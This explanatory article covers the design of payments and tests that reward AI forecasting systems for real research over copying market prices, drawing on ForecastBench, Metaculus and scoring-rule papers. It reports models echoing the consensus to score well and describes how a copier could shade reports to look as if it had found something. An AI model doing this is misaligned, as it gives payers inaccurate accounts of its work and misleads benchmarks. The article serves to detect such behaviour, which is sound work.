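# Paying AI forecasters for honest research instead of copying the consensus

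## Why paying for accuracy can reward copying

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. For example, a forecast of 0.40 that a company will file for a stock-market listing before March means a 40% chance that it will. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of roughly 0.40. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people submit probabilities directly and the site shows the crowd median. In both cases, the consensus is the public forecast, which anyone can read for free.

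AI systems now make these forecasts too. They usually consist of a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through a long research process, which makes them slower and more expensive than an ordinary chatbot (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best of them now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, though experts think they still trail on conditional questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" In the latest Metaculus tournament, ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points a question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

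The payer (economists say "principal") offers a reward for a forecast. The forecaster is the AI system and, where money is involved, also its operator, the person or company that runs it. The forecaster can do research, which means costly work that can change its answer, such as searches, model calls, reasoning, or simulation. Or it can copy, which means submitting the consensus, perhaps slightly adjusted, at almost no cost. If the payer rewards accuracy, copying may earn nearly as much as research because the consensus is usually quite accurate.

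Models do copy the consensus when they can. ForecastBench is a benchmark that scores AI systems on their forecasts of future events, and one version of it includes a recent market price in the prompt. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 led the models on market questions in that version, ahead of several newer ones. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 had no access to news, so repeating the price was arguably its best option, but its top ranking was very little evidence of its ability to forecast.

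### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. The obvious rule, which pays the forecaster the probability it gave to whatever happened, can reward dishonest reports. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. She earns 0.54 on average if she reports those probabilities, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

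A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting the true belief is optimal; it is strictly proper if no other report does as well. The best known is the quadratic score, which depends on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. That squared gap is the Brier score, and lower is better. Let a forecaster believe the probability is p and report x. Its expected squared gap is

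p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²
= (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report. The term (x − p)² is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the smallest expected gap and the largest expected payment.

The other common rule, the log score, pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of zero would score minus infinity. Neyman recommends the log score where the payer cares about the difference between very small probabilities and extremely small ones.

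### Honesty and effort

A proper rule gives a forecaster reason to report its belief honestly, but that doesn't ensure the forecaster learns much before forming the belief. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. The forecaster must give the probability that a single flip tomorrow lands heads, and today it can flip the coin as many times as it likes at a fixed cost per flip. The honest answer is 1/2 if it makes no flips, and would be the coin's true bias if it could flip forever. Neyman and colleagues call both answers accurate because each is right given the flips behind it, but they call the second more precise because it rests on more flips. Every proper rule makes honesty the best policy in both cases, but proper rules differ in how many flips they make worth paying for, a question Neyman and colleagues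 trace to work by Osband in 1989.

A copier is in the position of the forecaster who never flips. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training language models to forecast, splits a forecaster's shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the difference between the probability that all the available evidence supports and the probability that the evidence the forecaster gathered supports. The reporting gap is the difference between that second probability and the one the forecaster reports. If a copier has looked only at the consensus and believes it, it is reporting honestly and its reporting gap is zero, so its entire shortfall comes from information it didn't gather.

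A payer can't get more effort by tolerating a little dishonesty. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the reason. If forecasters do best under some rule by shading their reports, the payer can replace it with a rule that asks for their true belief and then pays whatever the best shaded report would have earned. Payments are the same as before in every outcome, so the reward for research is the same, but forecasters no longer have a reason to shade. The payer can therefore insist on honesty and look for the proper rule that produces the most effort.

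### What research earns

Suppose the consensus on a yes/no question is 0.40, and the forecaster takes that as its prior, or belief before research. Research costs $1.40, a plausible bill for searches and model calls. It leaves the forecaster with a posterior, or belief after research, of 0.70 with probability 1/3 or 0.25 with probability 2/3. Weighted by their probabilities, the posteriors must average to 0.40, because a forecaster that expected research to raise its belief should have raised it already.

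The payer offers K(1 − squared error) dollars, so a perfect forecast earns K dollars. By the algebra above, an honest forecaster with belief p expects to earn K(1 − p(1 − p)) dollars.

| What the forecaster does | Belief it reports | Expected payment | With K = $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the consensus | 0.40 | 0.760K | $30.40 |
| Researches, and the news is favourable (chance 1/3) | 0.70 | 0.790K | $31.60 |
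| Researches, and the news is unfavourable (chance 2/3) | 0.25 | 0.8125K | $32.50 |
| Researches, average of both cases | 0.70 or 0.25 | 0.805K | $32.20 |

The gain from research is the expected payment after research minus the expected payment for copying, before costs. Here it is 0.805K − 0.760K, or 0.045K. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) set out to maximise this gain in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*. Neyman explains that under the quadratic score, new information is worth the squared distance between the old belief and the new one. The average squared distance is (1/3)(0.30)² + (2/3)(0.15)² = 0.045, which matches the gain above and is the variance of the posterior. The gain therefore grows with how far research can move the belief, and it is almost zero if research can only move it slightly.

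For research to pay, 0.045K must exceed $1.40, so K must exceed about $31. At that level, the copier expects $23.64, and the researcher expects $25.04, or $23.64 after costs. The payer therefore has to offer more than $23 for a number already on a public website before $1.40 of research breaks even. Doubling K doubles both the gain from research and the copier's expected payment. The quadratic score is poorly suited to encouraging research, and Li and colleagues show that it can fall very far short of the best rule.

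These are averages, and results on single questions are noisy. The researcher earns less than the copier if research moves the belief to 0.25 and the event happens, or moves it to 0.70 and the event does not happen. Together these cases have a 4 in 15 chance, so even good research earns less than copying on more than a quarter of questions. An operator with hundreds of questions can ignore this because the luck evens out, but one with a few large payments at stake may not be able to. A risk-averse forecaster also does not simply maximise its expected payment. Under the quadratic score, it would move its report from 0.70 towards 0.50 to narrow the gap between its possible payments. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* examines which rules keep such a forecaster honest.

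The $31 threshold also depends on the researcher's answer staying private until everyone has submitted. Suppose the payer scores each forecaster separately, and a rival sees the answer in time to repeat it. With K at $40, both expect $32.20, but the researcher keeps only $30.80 after paying $1.40 for its research. Raising K does not help, because it raises both payments equally and the researcher still bears the $1.40 alone. Economists call the rival's strategy free-riding. Each forecaster would rather wait for another to do the research, but if they all wait, nobody does it, and each collects $30.40 for repeating 0.40.

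### When copying does harm

Using the consensus is reasonable. The researcher in the example starts from 0.40 and would do worse if it ignored that number and relied only on its own findings. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that the market price or crowd forecast is the most powerful single input an AI system can have on ForecastBench's market questions. Human forecasters see the consensus too, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that their incentives differ, since people on forecasting sites gain by being better than the crowd. A sensible forecaster starts at the consensus, looks for evidence, and moves as far as the evidence warrants, which is sometimes not at all. A report of 0.40 may therefore come from an hour of searching that turned up nothing or from a system that did no work, and the payer can't tell which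 from the number.

Some cases fall between honest research and copying. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, describes a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The system did only as well as the market. According to its written reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so much of the evidence it gathered was the consensus.

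Whether copying matters depends on what the payer already knows. Someone who doesn't know the chance of a listing before March and wants one cheap forecast is well served by a system that looks up the market and reports 0.40, as long as they don't pay a research price for it. The same answer is useless to a payer who has already checked the market. Worse, a payer who collects ten forecasts near 0.40 may take them for ten independent confirmations when all ten were copied from the market.

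Copying also makes accuracy an unreliable measure of skill. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment replied that nobody had explored whether the top systems forecast independently or pass on market prices "with extra steps". According to the institute, the leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, does carry out research, generating sub-questions, retrieving current information and combining several models. That makes pure copying unlikely, but it doesn't establish how much of the system's accuracy on market questions comes from the research and how much from the prices.

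### Forms of payment

"Payment" can mean a fee, a prize, a training reward or a promise in a prompt, and the arithmetic above does not apply equally to all of them.

It applies most directly to fees. Startups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell AI forecasts and compete with teams of human superforecasters, who by Alexander's estimate cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The operator decides how many searches and model calls each question gets, and it pays the $1.40 itself. If its fee depends on a score, K is in dollars, so the operator can compare the gain with what it spends.

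A forecaster's prize depends on other entrants' scores as well as their own, which changes the incentives for both effort and honesty. Metaculus' *FutureEval* offers bot makers $175,000 a year, including $50,000 for each main season. In the spring 2026 season, 111 outside bots competed for the $50,000 on 297 scored questions. Split evenly, that is about $1.50 per bot per question, barely more than the cost of research in the example, though bot makers hoping to win won't base their decisions on the average. Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

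A training reward is a number that software uses to adjust a model so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. The model receives no money. Ye and colleagues use the negative Brier score as the reward, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scoring rules as rewards. The model is penalised for doing research only if the developer includes that penalty in the reward. AlphaBet's reward penalises badly formatted output but not searches, so a model trained there has no equivalent of the $1.40 saving.

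The remaining option is to promise the model a reward for doing well, but the evidence that this works is poor. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models money for correct answers on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found no detectable effect. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 forecasting questions with models from 2024. Their "Tipping" and "Scoring Rule" prompts each worsened the Brier score by 0.006, which is within the noise.

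Money may be the wrong incentive for a language model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested incentives based on each model's apparent preferences. Zhou and Ackerman had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and used the choices to infer each model's ranking. They then asked for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, its work won 76.8% of its comparisons.

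None of these three experiments let a model decide how many searches to run, so they do not test research effort directly. Still, they give little reason to expect that writing K(1 − squared error) into a prompt will produce more research. Asking the model to work hard costs nothing and seems more likely to help.

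## Measuring what a forecaster adds to the consensus

A payer who can't watch a forecaster work can still test its forecasts. The payer can score them against the price the forecaster saw, ask the same questions with and without showing the price, estimate how much weight the forecasts deserve when combined with the price, or count how many nearly match it. A forecaster can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the payer needs to know what each one measures.

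### Scoring against the price

For each resolved question, take the squared error of the price and subtract the squared error of the forecast:

(price − outcome)² − (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose the price was 0.40 and the forecaster said 0.70. If the event happens, the difference is 0.36 − 0.09, or 0.27 in the forecaster's favour. If it doesn't, the difference is 0.16 − 0.49, or −0.33. A forecaster that copies the price and submits 0.40 gets zero in both cases. Its average therefore stays at zero even on a run of easy questions, which would raise everybody's ordinary accuracy score.

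The payer should look at a forecaster's average score relative to the market price and ignore its rank. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) explains that when all forecasters answer the same questions, accounting for the price's error shifts every average by the same constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Vaticinus, which develops its own forecasting systems, checked this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and the ranking matched the plain Brier ranking every time. In the July 2024 round, the leader among 130 model set-ups was GPT-4o with the price in its prompt. Its Brier score was 0.100, while the price alone scored 0.069 (lower is better). All 130 set-ups had negative averages, and 14 of the top 15 had the price in their prompts.

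An average near zero may come from copying, from honest research that seldom found anything, or from good research reported too confidently. A clearly positive average is better evidence of useful research, provided the payer compares each forecast with the price when the forecast was submitted. If the payer recorded the price a week earlier, a forecaster can get a positive average by copying the newer price.

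### How many questions it takes

In the example from the previous section, research moves the belief from 0.40 to either 0.70 or 0.25. That gives four possible results on each question.

| Belief after research | Event | Chance | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Happens | 0.233 | +0.2700 |
| 0.70 | Does not happen | 0.100 | −0.3300 |
| 0.25 | Happens | 0.167 | −0.2025 |
| 0.25 | Does not happen | 0.500 | +0.0975 |

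The mean is 0.045, the gain from research worked out earlier. The standard deviation is about 0.194, more than four times as large, so luck swamps skill on any one question. The number of resolved questions the payer needs is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.194 / 0.045)² ≈ 145.

The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, so a forecaster with no real advantage or disadvantage would look different from the price one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the payer would detect this researcher's advantage four times in five. Research on all 145 questions costs only about $200, at $1.40 each, so waiting for them to resolve may be the harder part.

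This researcher is also unusually good. If research moved its belief only half as far, to 0.55 or 0.325, the mean gain would fall to a quarter but the standard deviation would fall only by about half, so the payer would need about 670 questions. Ten questions about the same election also provide less information than ten unrelated ones, because one surprise can decide them all.

Testing many forecasters again raises the number of questions needed, because some will look good by luck. With 527 candidates and the strictest standard correction, which divides the 5% false-positive rate among them, the payer would need more than 400 questions to detect even the original researcher.

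### The copier line

ForecastBench is the largest public test of this kind. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half are "dataset" questions generated from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The organisers fix each question set ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey human forecasters, and send it to AI teams 24 hours before the deadline (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). For each market question they include the crowd forecast from the day they made the set, called the freeze value, so everyone starts with a consensus that is ten days old by the deadline.

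The leaderboard uses an index from 0 to 100, whose formula *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* sets out. On market questions, the organisers take the squared error of the forecast, subtract the squared error of the market price on the due date, and add back the market's average squared error, C. They average the results and compute

index = 100 × (1 − √average).

A forecaster whose errors equal the market's on average therefore scores 100 × (1 − √C). In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) pointed out that this formula implies a score for copying the market, which the leaderboard doesn't show, and calculated that score from the benchmark's public code and data.

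On 11 August 2026 C was 0.0769, so matching the due-date price would have earned 72.26. The freeze value is older and slightly less accurate. On the 3,175 resolved questions where Dominus had both prices, the freeze value had a Brier score of 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the due-date price. Allowing for that difference, a forecaster that submitted every freeze value unchanged would have scored 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line.

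| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models without the price, median | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price, median | 68.1 |
| A copier of the price shown | 70.9 |
| A copier of the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's leading entry | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the 70.93 they would have earned by copying the consensus.

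Dominus then tested entries individually, including many that are not on the leaderboard. The data covered 423,396 resolved market forecasts, and 527 entries had at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus resampled its questions 2,000 times to see whether its average difference from the market price could be due to chance. After a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

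Two entries clearly beat the market price before the correction. Cassi's average squared error was 0.0220 lower than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median's was 0.0173 lower (p = 0.017). Dominus calculates that about two of the roughly 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market would do this well by chance if none of them had a real advantage.

Dominus nevertheless thinks these two should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That reason is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, drew attention to Cassi in July because it had just overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, and many of the same results presumably went into the August test. The superforecasters'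 sample is small, with only 57 resolved market questions. Judging by the width of their confidence interval, a sample of that size would detect a true advantage of 0.0173 only about half the time.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown (the freeze value), but the test compares them with the due-date price. An entry that exactly copied the freeze value would trail the due-date price by 0.0076 on average and, with enough questions, could itself count as significantly worse. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price they were shown. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because tournament entrants have tools. That is reasonable, but it also means that a system could look up the live price just before the deadline and score close to 72.26, which Dominus says copying cannot achieve.

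Both copier scores change with C. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and their average advantage over the market has stayed the same, but their index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because C rose 37%. A payer comparing forecasters across dates should use the average difference from the price, or recalculate the copier line for each date.

### The argument over parity

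The parity claim comes from a different comparison, between AI systems and the superforecaster median. The Forecasting Research Institute could not reject equal accuracy for Cassi (p = 0.41), two xAI entries (0.16 and 0.15) or one from Google DeepMind (0.14). Those results don't establish equal accuracy, and they don't show whether either side adds information beyond the price. The institute also warns that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time.

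Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied that the AI systems had been compared with a two-year-old snapshot of superforecasters "working largely alone". Its point about the date is sound, and the institute plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Its point about working alone is weaker, because Karger and colleagues report that, halfway through the nine-day exercise, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question.

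In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* suggested that GPT-4.5 was probably not the only copier, and that other entrants were fetching live market prices at submission. The copier line partly addresses this concern, since a system that only copied market prices would score about 72, and Cassi scored 76.6. Unless Cassi has been lucky, it is adding something to the consensus.

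A smaller study, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compares an AI forecaster directly with the crowd. Its system, BLF, searches the web step by step while keeping a written summary of the evidence and a running probability. The baseline uses no AI model and submits the market price on market questions and a historical base rate on dataset questions. Over 400 past questions, BLF beat this baseline by 3.4 index points, which was statistically significant. However, most of the gain came from dataset questions, where BLF had only a base rate to beat. On the 200 market questions, it led by 2.3 points, which was not significant. It led by 5.1 points in one round of these questions and trailed slightly in the other.

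### Questions with room for improvement

Research can add little when the market price is near 0 or 1. If a price of 0.05 is well calibrated, its expected squared error is 0.0475, so even a perfect forecaster can't improve on it by more than that on average. At a price of 0.40, the limit is 0.24. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so even a skilled forecaster has little room to improve on the market for those questions. Dominus found that entries did best relative to the market where the price was least certain, though this pattern was much weaker among the strongest 90.

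In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) found a similar pattern on Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. They asked ten models about 150 markets at five points between opening and closing, with and without web search, and kept the market price out of the prompts. They measured skill as one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so a positive score means the model beat the market. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.167 just after opening and −0.829 just before closing. Four of the ten models beat the market at the start, and none did at the end.

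Results split just as sharply by how uncertain the market was. When the price was within ten points of 50%, seven of the ten models beat the market, led by Claude at +0.301. When it was within ten points of 0% or 100%, all ten lost badly. Part of that contrast comes from the measure, because the market's error is tiny when the price is near 0% or 100%, so a small absolute mistake becomes a large ratio. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect fewer traders and so miss public information that a model could find. They report no confidence intervals, and stronger models have come out since.

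Claude disagreed with the market price by more than 20 points in 303 cases. It was closer to the outcome in 81% of these disagreements on near-even markets, but in only 20% on markets with a strong consensus. A payer who wants to find out whether a forecaster does useful research should therefore ask early and about uncertain events. The result will apply to questions of that kind, and the payer can reasonably keep using the market price for the rest.

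### Running the questions with and without the price

If the payer controls the prompt, it can run the same forecaster twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. The difficulty of the questions cancels out, so the difference in score measures how much the price helps.

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. Across 2,916 matched pairs in 30 runs, Dominus found that showing the price raised the index in 29 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. Without the price, the models scored 51.5, barely above the 50 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. With it they scored 68.1, which is still below the score for copying the price, so on average their changes made the forecast slightly less accurate.

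A model's improvement when it sees the market price can be mistaken for skill. In the original 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved its Brier score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107 when it had the price (the "freeze value"). Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) calculated in *AIA Forecaster* that the market price alone scored 0.096 on the same questions, so the model would have done better by repeating it.

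Alur and colleagues ran the same comparison on their own system, the AIA Forecaster from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents research a question separately, and a supervisor resolves their disagreements. The system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, beating the price both times. That is a much better sign, although the set had only 76 questions. To stop the system from finding the price in the first condition, they blocked the main prediction-market websites. Any payer whose forecaster can search has to do the same, and even then the forecaster may find the odds quoted in a news article.

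This test shows whether a forecaster has any ability of its own, which matters most for questions that have no market. It can't show by itself whether the forecaster improves on the price, so the payer also needs the price's score. The test also requires the operator's cooperation, and ForecastBench has no paired runs for outside entries such as Cassi's.

The way a forecaster uses the consensus also seems to matter. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models of modest size predict companies' next quarterly earnings per share from their official filings and the analysts' average forecast. The models gave their own figure in one condition and an adjustment to the analysts' average in the other. Requiring an adjustment raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' range from 41% to 60%, but the forecasts became less accurate.

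The size of that loss is doubtful. The mean error rose by 10.8 on the earnings-per-share scale, although the prompt limited adjustments to 3 in either direction, so a few extreme cases probably account for most of the increase. The comparison with individual analysts is less sensitive to extremes. Anchoring made the forecasts look more like the experts', but it made no clear difference to how often the models beat the median analyst, and they beat the best analyst 7.4 percentage points less often.

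### Estimating a forecast's weight beside the price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still know something the market doesn't. To find out, the payer can look for the mixture of forecast and price that would have predicted past outcomes best:

mixture = w × forecast + (1 − w) × price

The payer chooses the w between 0 and 1 that gives the smallest average squared error. If w is zero, the forecast should get no weight once the price is known.

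Alur and colleagues combined the AIA Forecaster's forecasts with market prices on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets about politics, economics and technology. The market alone was more accurate than the AIA Forecaster alone, with a Brier score of 0.111 against 0.126. But the best mixture gave the AIA Forecaster a weight of 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.47, and scored 0.106, better than either alone. At that weight, a market price of 0.40 and an AIA forecast of 0.70 combine to about 0.50. A payer who only compared the two on accuracy would have discarded a useful forecast.

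The 1,610 questions provide less evidence than 1,610 separate markets would, because Alur and colleagues asked about each of 322 markets on five dates, and all five forecasts for a market share one outcome. The weight also depends on the market. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster received 0.87 of the weight, and combining its forecasts with the market price did not improve its score.

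The method works poorly for ranking individual forecasters. If a forecast always equals the price, every w fits equally well, and if it nearly does, a little noise in the data can change w a lot. Vaticinus estimated a similar weight for ForecastBench's baseline models, using a regression on the log odds, and repeated the estimate on random halves of the questions. The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 when the models were ranked by Brier score.

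Vaticinus therefore pooled thousands of forecasts and measured how much better a statistical model predicts outcomes when it has the forecast as well as the price. It measured the improvement in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, and subtracted the small improvement that even a useless extra variable produces by chance. Across 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, the baseline models added about 0.001 nats per forecast, raising the probability given to the actual outcome by roughly a tenth of one percent. The figure didn't grow as newer models arrived.

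Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, or nearly 10%, in the one round that included them. Part of this may come from timing. Vaticinus appears to use the freeze value as its price, and the superforecasters worked for nine days after the organisers made the question set, so they could read news that the price did not reflect. On 56 questions, Vaticinus reports a Brier score of 0.087 for their median forecast and 0.131 for the price. Dominus used the due-date price on almost the same questions and reports 0.083 for the median forecast and 0.100 for the price. More than half of the superforecasters' advantage disappears when the price is as recent as their forecasts.

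The near-zero result for the baseline models is compatible with the AIA result because most of those models had little or no chance to do research, whereas the AIA Forecaster searches extensively. In Vaticinus's data, outside entries that use search and other tools added more, an average of about 0.004 nats, but that average fell to almost nothing without their single best round.

### Counting near-copies

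The easiest test is to count how many forecasts fall within half a percentage point of the price. The payer can run it on the day the forecasts arrive, without waiting for outcomes.

Dominus applied it to the top 30 ForecastBench entries. One anonymous entry was within half a point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts, another on 58%, and several more on 41% to 47%. Among all the forecast sets with enough questions, 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, and nine of those were above 0.99.

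These counts identify forecasters worth investigating, but they don't prove copying. When half the questions have prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, a forecaster who never saw the price will often land within half a point of it. Dominus stresses that a forecast's resemblance to the price is not evidence of how the forecaster produced it, since outside entrants don't publish their prompts. The half-point cut-off is also arbitrary, and widening it raises the counts steeply. A copier can evade the test by moving every forecast by a point. The payer can make the count more informative by leaving out near-certain questions and comparing the remaining forecasts with ones the same forecaster made without seeing the price.

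How closely a forecaster matches the consensus reveals little about what it adds. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok search the web and forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. Each model's probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the betting odds at between 0.97 and 0.99. No model had a better Brier score than the odds, but the closest came within 0.002, a gap far too small to show which was more accurate over 104 matches.

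Claude mentioned the betting market in every explanation it wrote, while Gemini mentioned it in only 12% of its explanations. Gemini's forecasts followed the odds a little less closely than the others' but were still near them. Its forecasts and explanations don't show whether it reached similar numbers from the same team news or was influenced by odds it read but didn't mention.

Ding and colleagues also gave each model a virtual $100 to bet on each match. Claude bet against the market's favourite outcome in 58% of its bets, and lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets. Disagreeing with the consensus therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster did useful research, just as agreeing with it doesn't prove copying. Paying forecasters simply for disagreeing with the market price could easily lead to worse forecasts.

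## Choosing a scoring rule that makes research worth its cost

A payer can make research more attractive by changing the scoring rule rather than by paying for disagreement, which would go wrong. The forecaster in the earlier example can either copy the consensus of 0.40 or spend $1.40 on research that will leave it believing 0.70 (one time in three) or 0.25 (two times in three). Under the quadratic score, research broke even only when the maximum payment, K, reached about $31. Other proper scoring rules break even at a much smaller K.

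### Proper rules as curves

A scoring rule assigns each report two payments, one for each outcome. Under the quadratic score, a report of 0.70 pays 0.91K if the event happens and 0.51K if it doesn't. A forecaster with belief p expects that report to pay 0.91Kp + 0.51K(1 − p), which is a straight line when plotted against p. Every other report has its own line. The forecaster picks the report whose line is highest at its belief, and the rule is proper if that is always the honest report.

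Together the highest lines trace out a curve, H(p), which gives the expected payment of an honest forecaster with belief p. A curve built this way is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that the link also runs the other way, so any convex curve yields a proper rule. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, give the version for yes/no questions. A forecaster that reports r receives

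H(r) + H′(r)(1 − r) if the event happens,
H(r) − H′(r)r if it does not,

where H′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. For the quadratic score, H(p) is K(1 − p + p²). At 0.70 its height is 0.79K and its slope 0.4K, so the formula gives 0.91K and 0.51K, as above.

The copier keeps its prior and expects H(0.40). The researcher expects the average of H(0.70) and H(0.25), weighted by their chances. So

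gain from research = average of H(posterior) − H(prior).

On a graph, the gain from research is the gap, at the prior of 0.40, between the curve and a straight line joining its points at 0.25 and 0.70. Because the posteriors average to 0.40, the researcher's expected payment is the height of the line there, while the copier's is the height of the curve. If the curve is straight between the two posteriors, there is no gap and no reason to do research. The payer therefore wants a curve that lies as far as possible below the line at the prior.

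### The V-shaped rule

The payer could widen the gap by scaling up every payment, so a fair comparison has to limit the payments. Li and colleagues require every payment to lie between zero and a fixed maximum, and assume the payer knows the prior. They prove that the best curve is then a V made of two straight lines that meet at the prior.

The proof starts with any convex curve that respects the limits and replaces it with straight lines joining its points at 0, 0.40 and 1. The height at the prior doesn't change, and the height everywhere else is the same or greater, so the gain can't fall. The lines are also no steeper than the old curve was at its two ends, so the payments stay within the limits.

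The limits also determine how sharp the V can be. Let d be the difference between the slopes of its two arms. Switching from a low report to a high one raises the payment by 0.60d if the event happens and reduces it by 0.40d if it doesn't. Neither change can exceed K, so d can be at most K/0.60. The gain is d multiplied by the average rise in belief, counting falls as zero. That average is (1/3)(0.30), or 0.10, so the largest possible gain is 0.10K/0.60, or 0.167K, compared with 0.045K under the quadratic score.

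The cheapest version of this rule offers two bets.

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.40 | K | 0 |
| Below 0.40 | 0 | 0.667K |

Each bet is worth 0.40K to someone who believes the consensus. A researcher who ends up at 0.70 takes the high bet, worth 0.70K, and one who ends up at 0.25 takes the low bet, worth 0.50K. Researchers therefore expect 0.567K on average, and research breaks even when K is $8.40. Before costs, the copier then expects $3.36 and the researcher $4.76, compared with $23.64 and $25.04 at the quadratic score's break-even point.

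The V-shaped rule has an even bigger advantage when research reveals less, because its gain is proportional to how far research moves the belief, while the quadratic rule's gain is proportional to the square of that distance. If research moved the belief only half as far, to 0.55 or 0.325, K would have to be $16.80 under the V-shaped rule and $124 under the quadratic rule.

The idea extends to research that bears on many questions at once. For example, 20 questions might all have a consensus of 0.50, and one research project might have a 1 in 20 chance of settling each of them. If the payer divides K equally among 20 V-shaped rules, the gain is only 0.025K. Li and colleagues suggest letting the forecaster choose one question to be scored on, with all of K depending on that score. The project has a 64% chance of settling at least one question, so the gain rises to 0.32K. They show that a rule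 of this type always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible gain. However, it gives the forecaster no financial reason to be careful about the other 19 answers.

### Getting a number as well as a side

When the consensus is 0.40, the V-shaped rule pays the same for a report of 0.41 as for one of 0.99. The payer can learn which side of the consensus a forecaster favours, but a forecaster that believes 0.70 has no particular reason to report 0.70. A copier expects the same payment on either side of the consensus, so it has no particular reason to report 0.40 and can submit 0.90 to look as if it has discovered something.

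Li and colleagues point out that mixing in any amount of a strictly proper rule, however small, makes an honest report the only optimal one. The table shows the effect of mixing in the quadratic score.

| Share of quadratic score | Gain from research | K needed | Expected loss from reporting 0.90 when the belief is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167K | $8.40 | $0 |
| 10% | 0.155K | $9.06 | $0.04 |
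| 25% | 0.136K | $10.28 | $0.10 |
| 50% | 0.106K | $13.23 | $0.26 |
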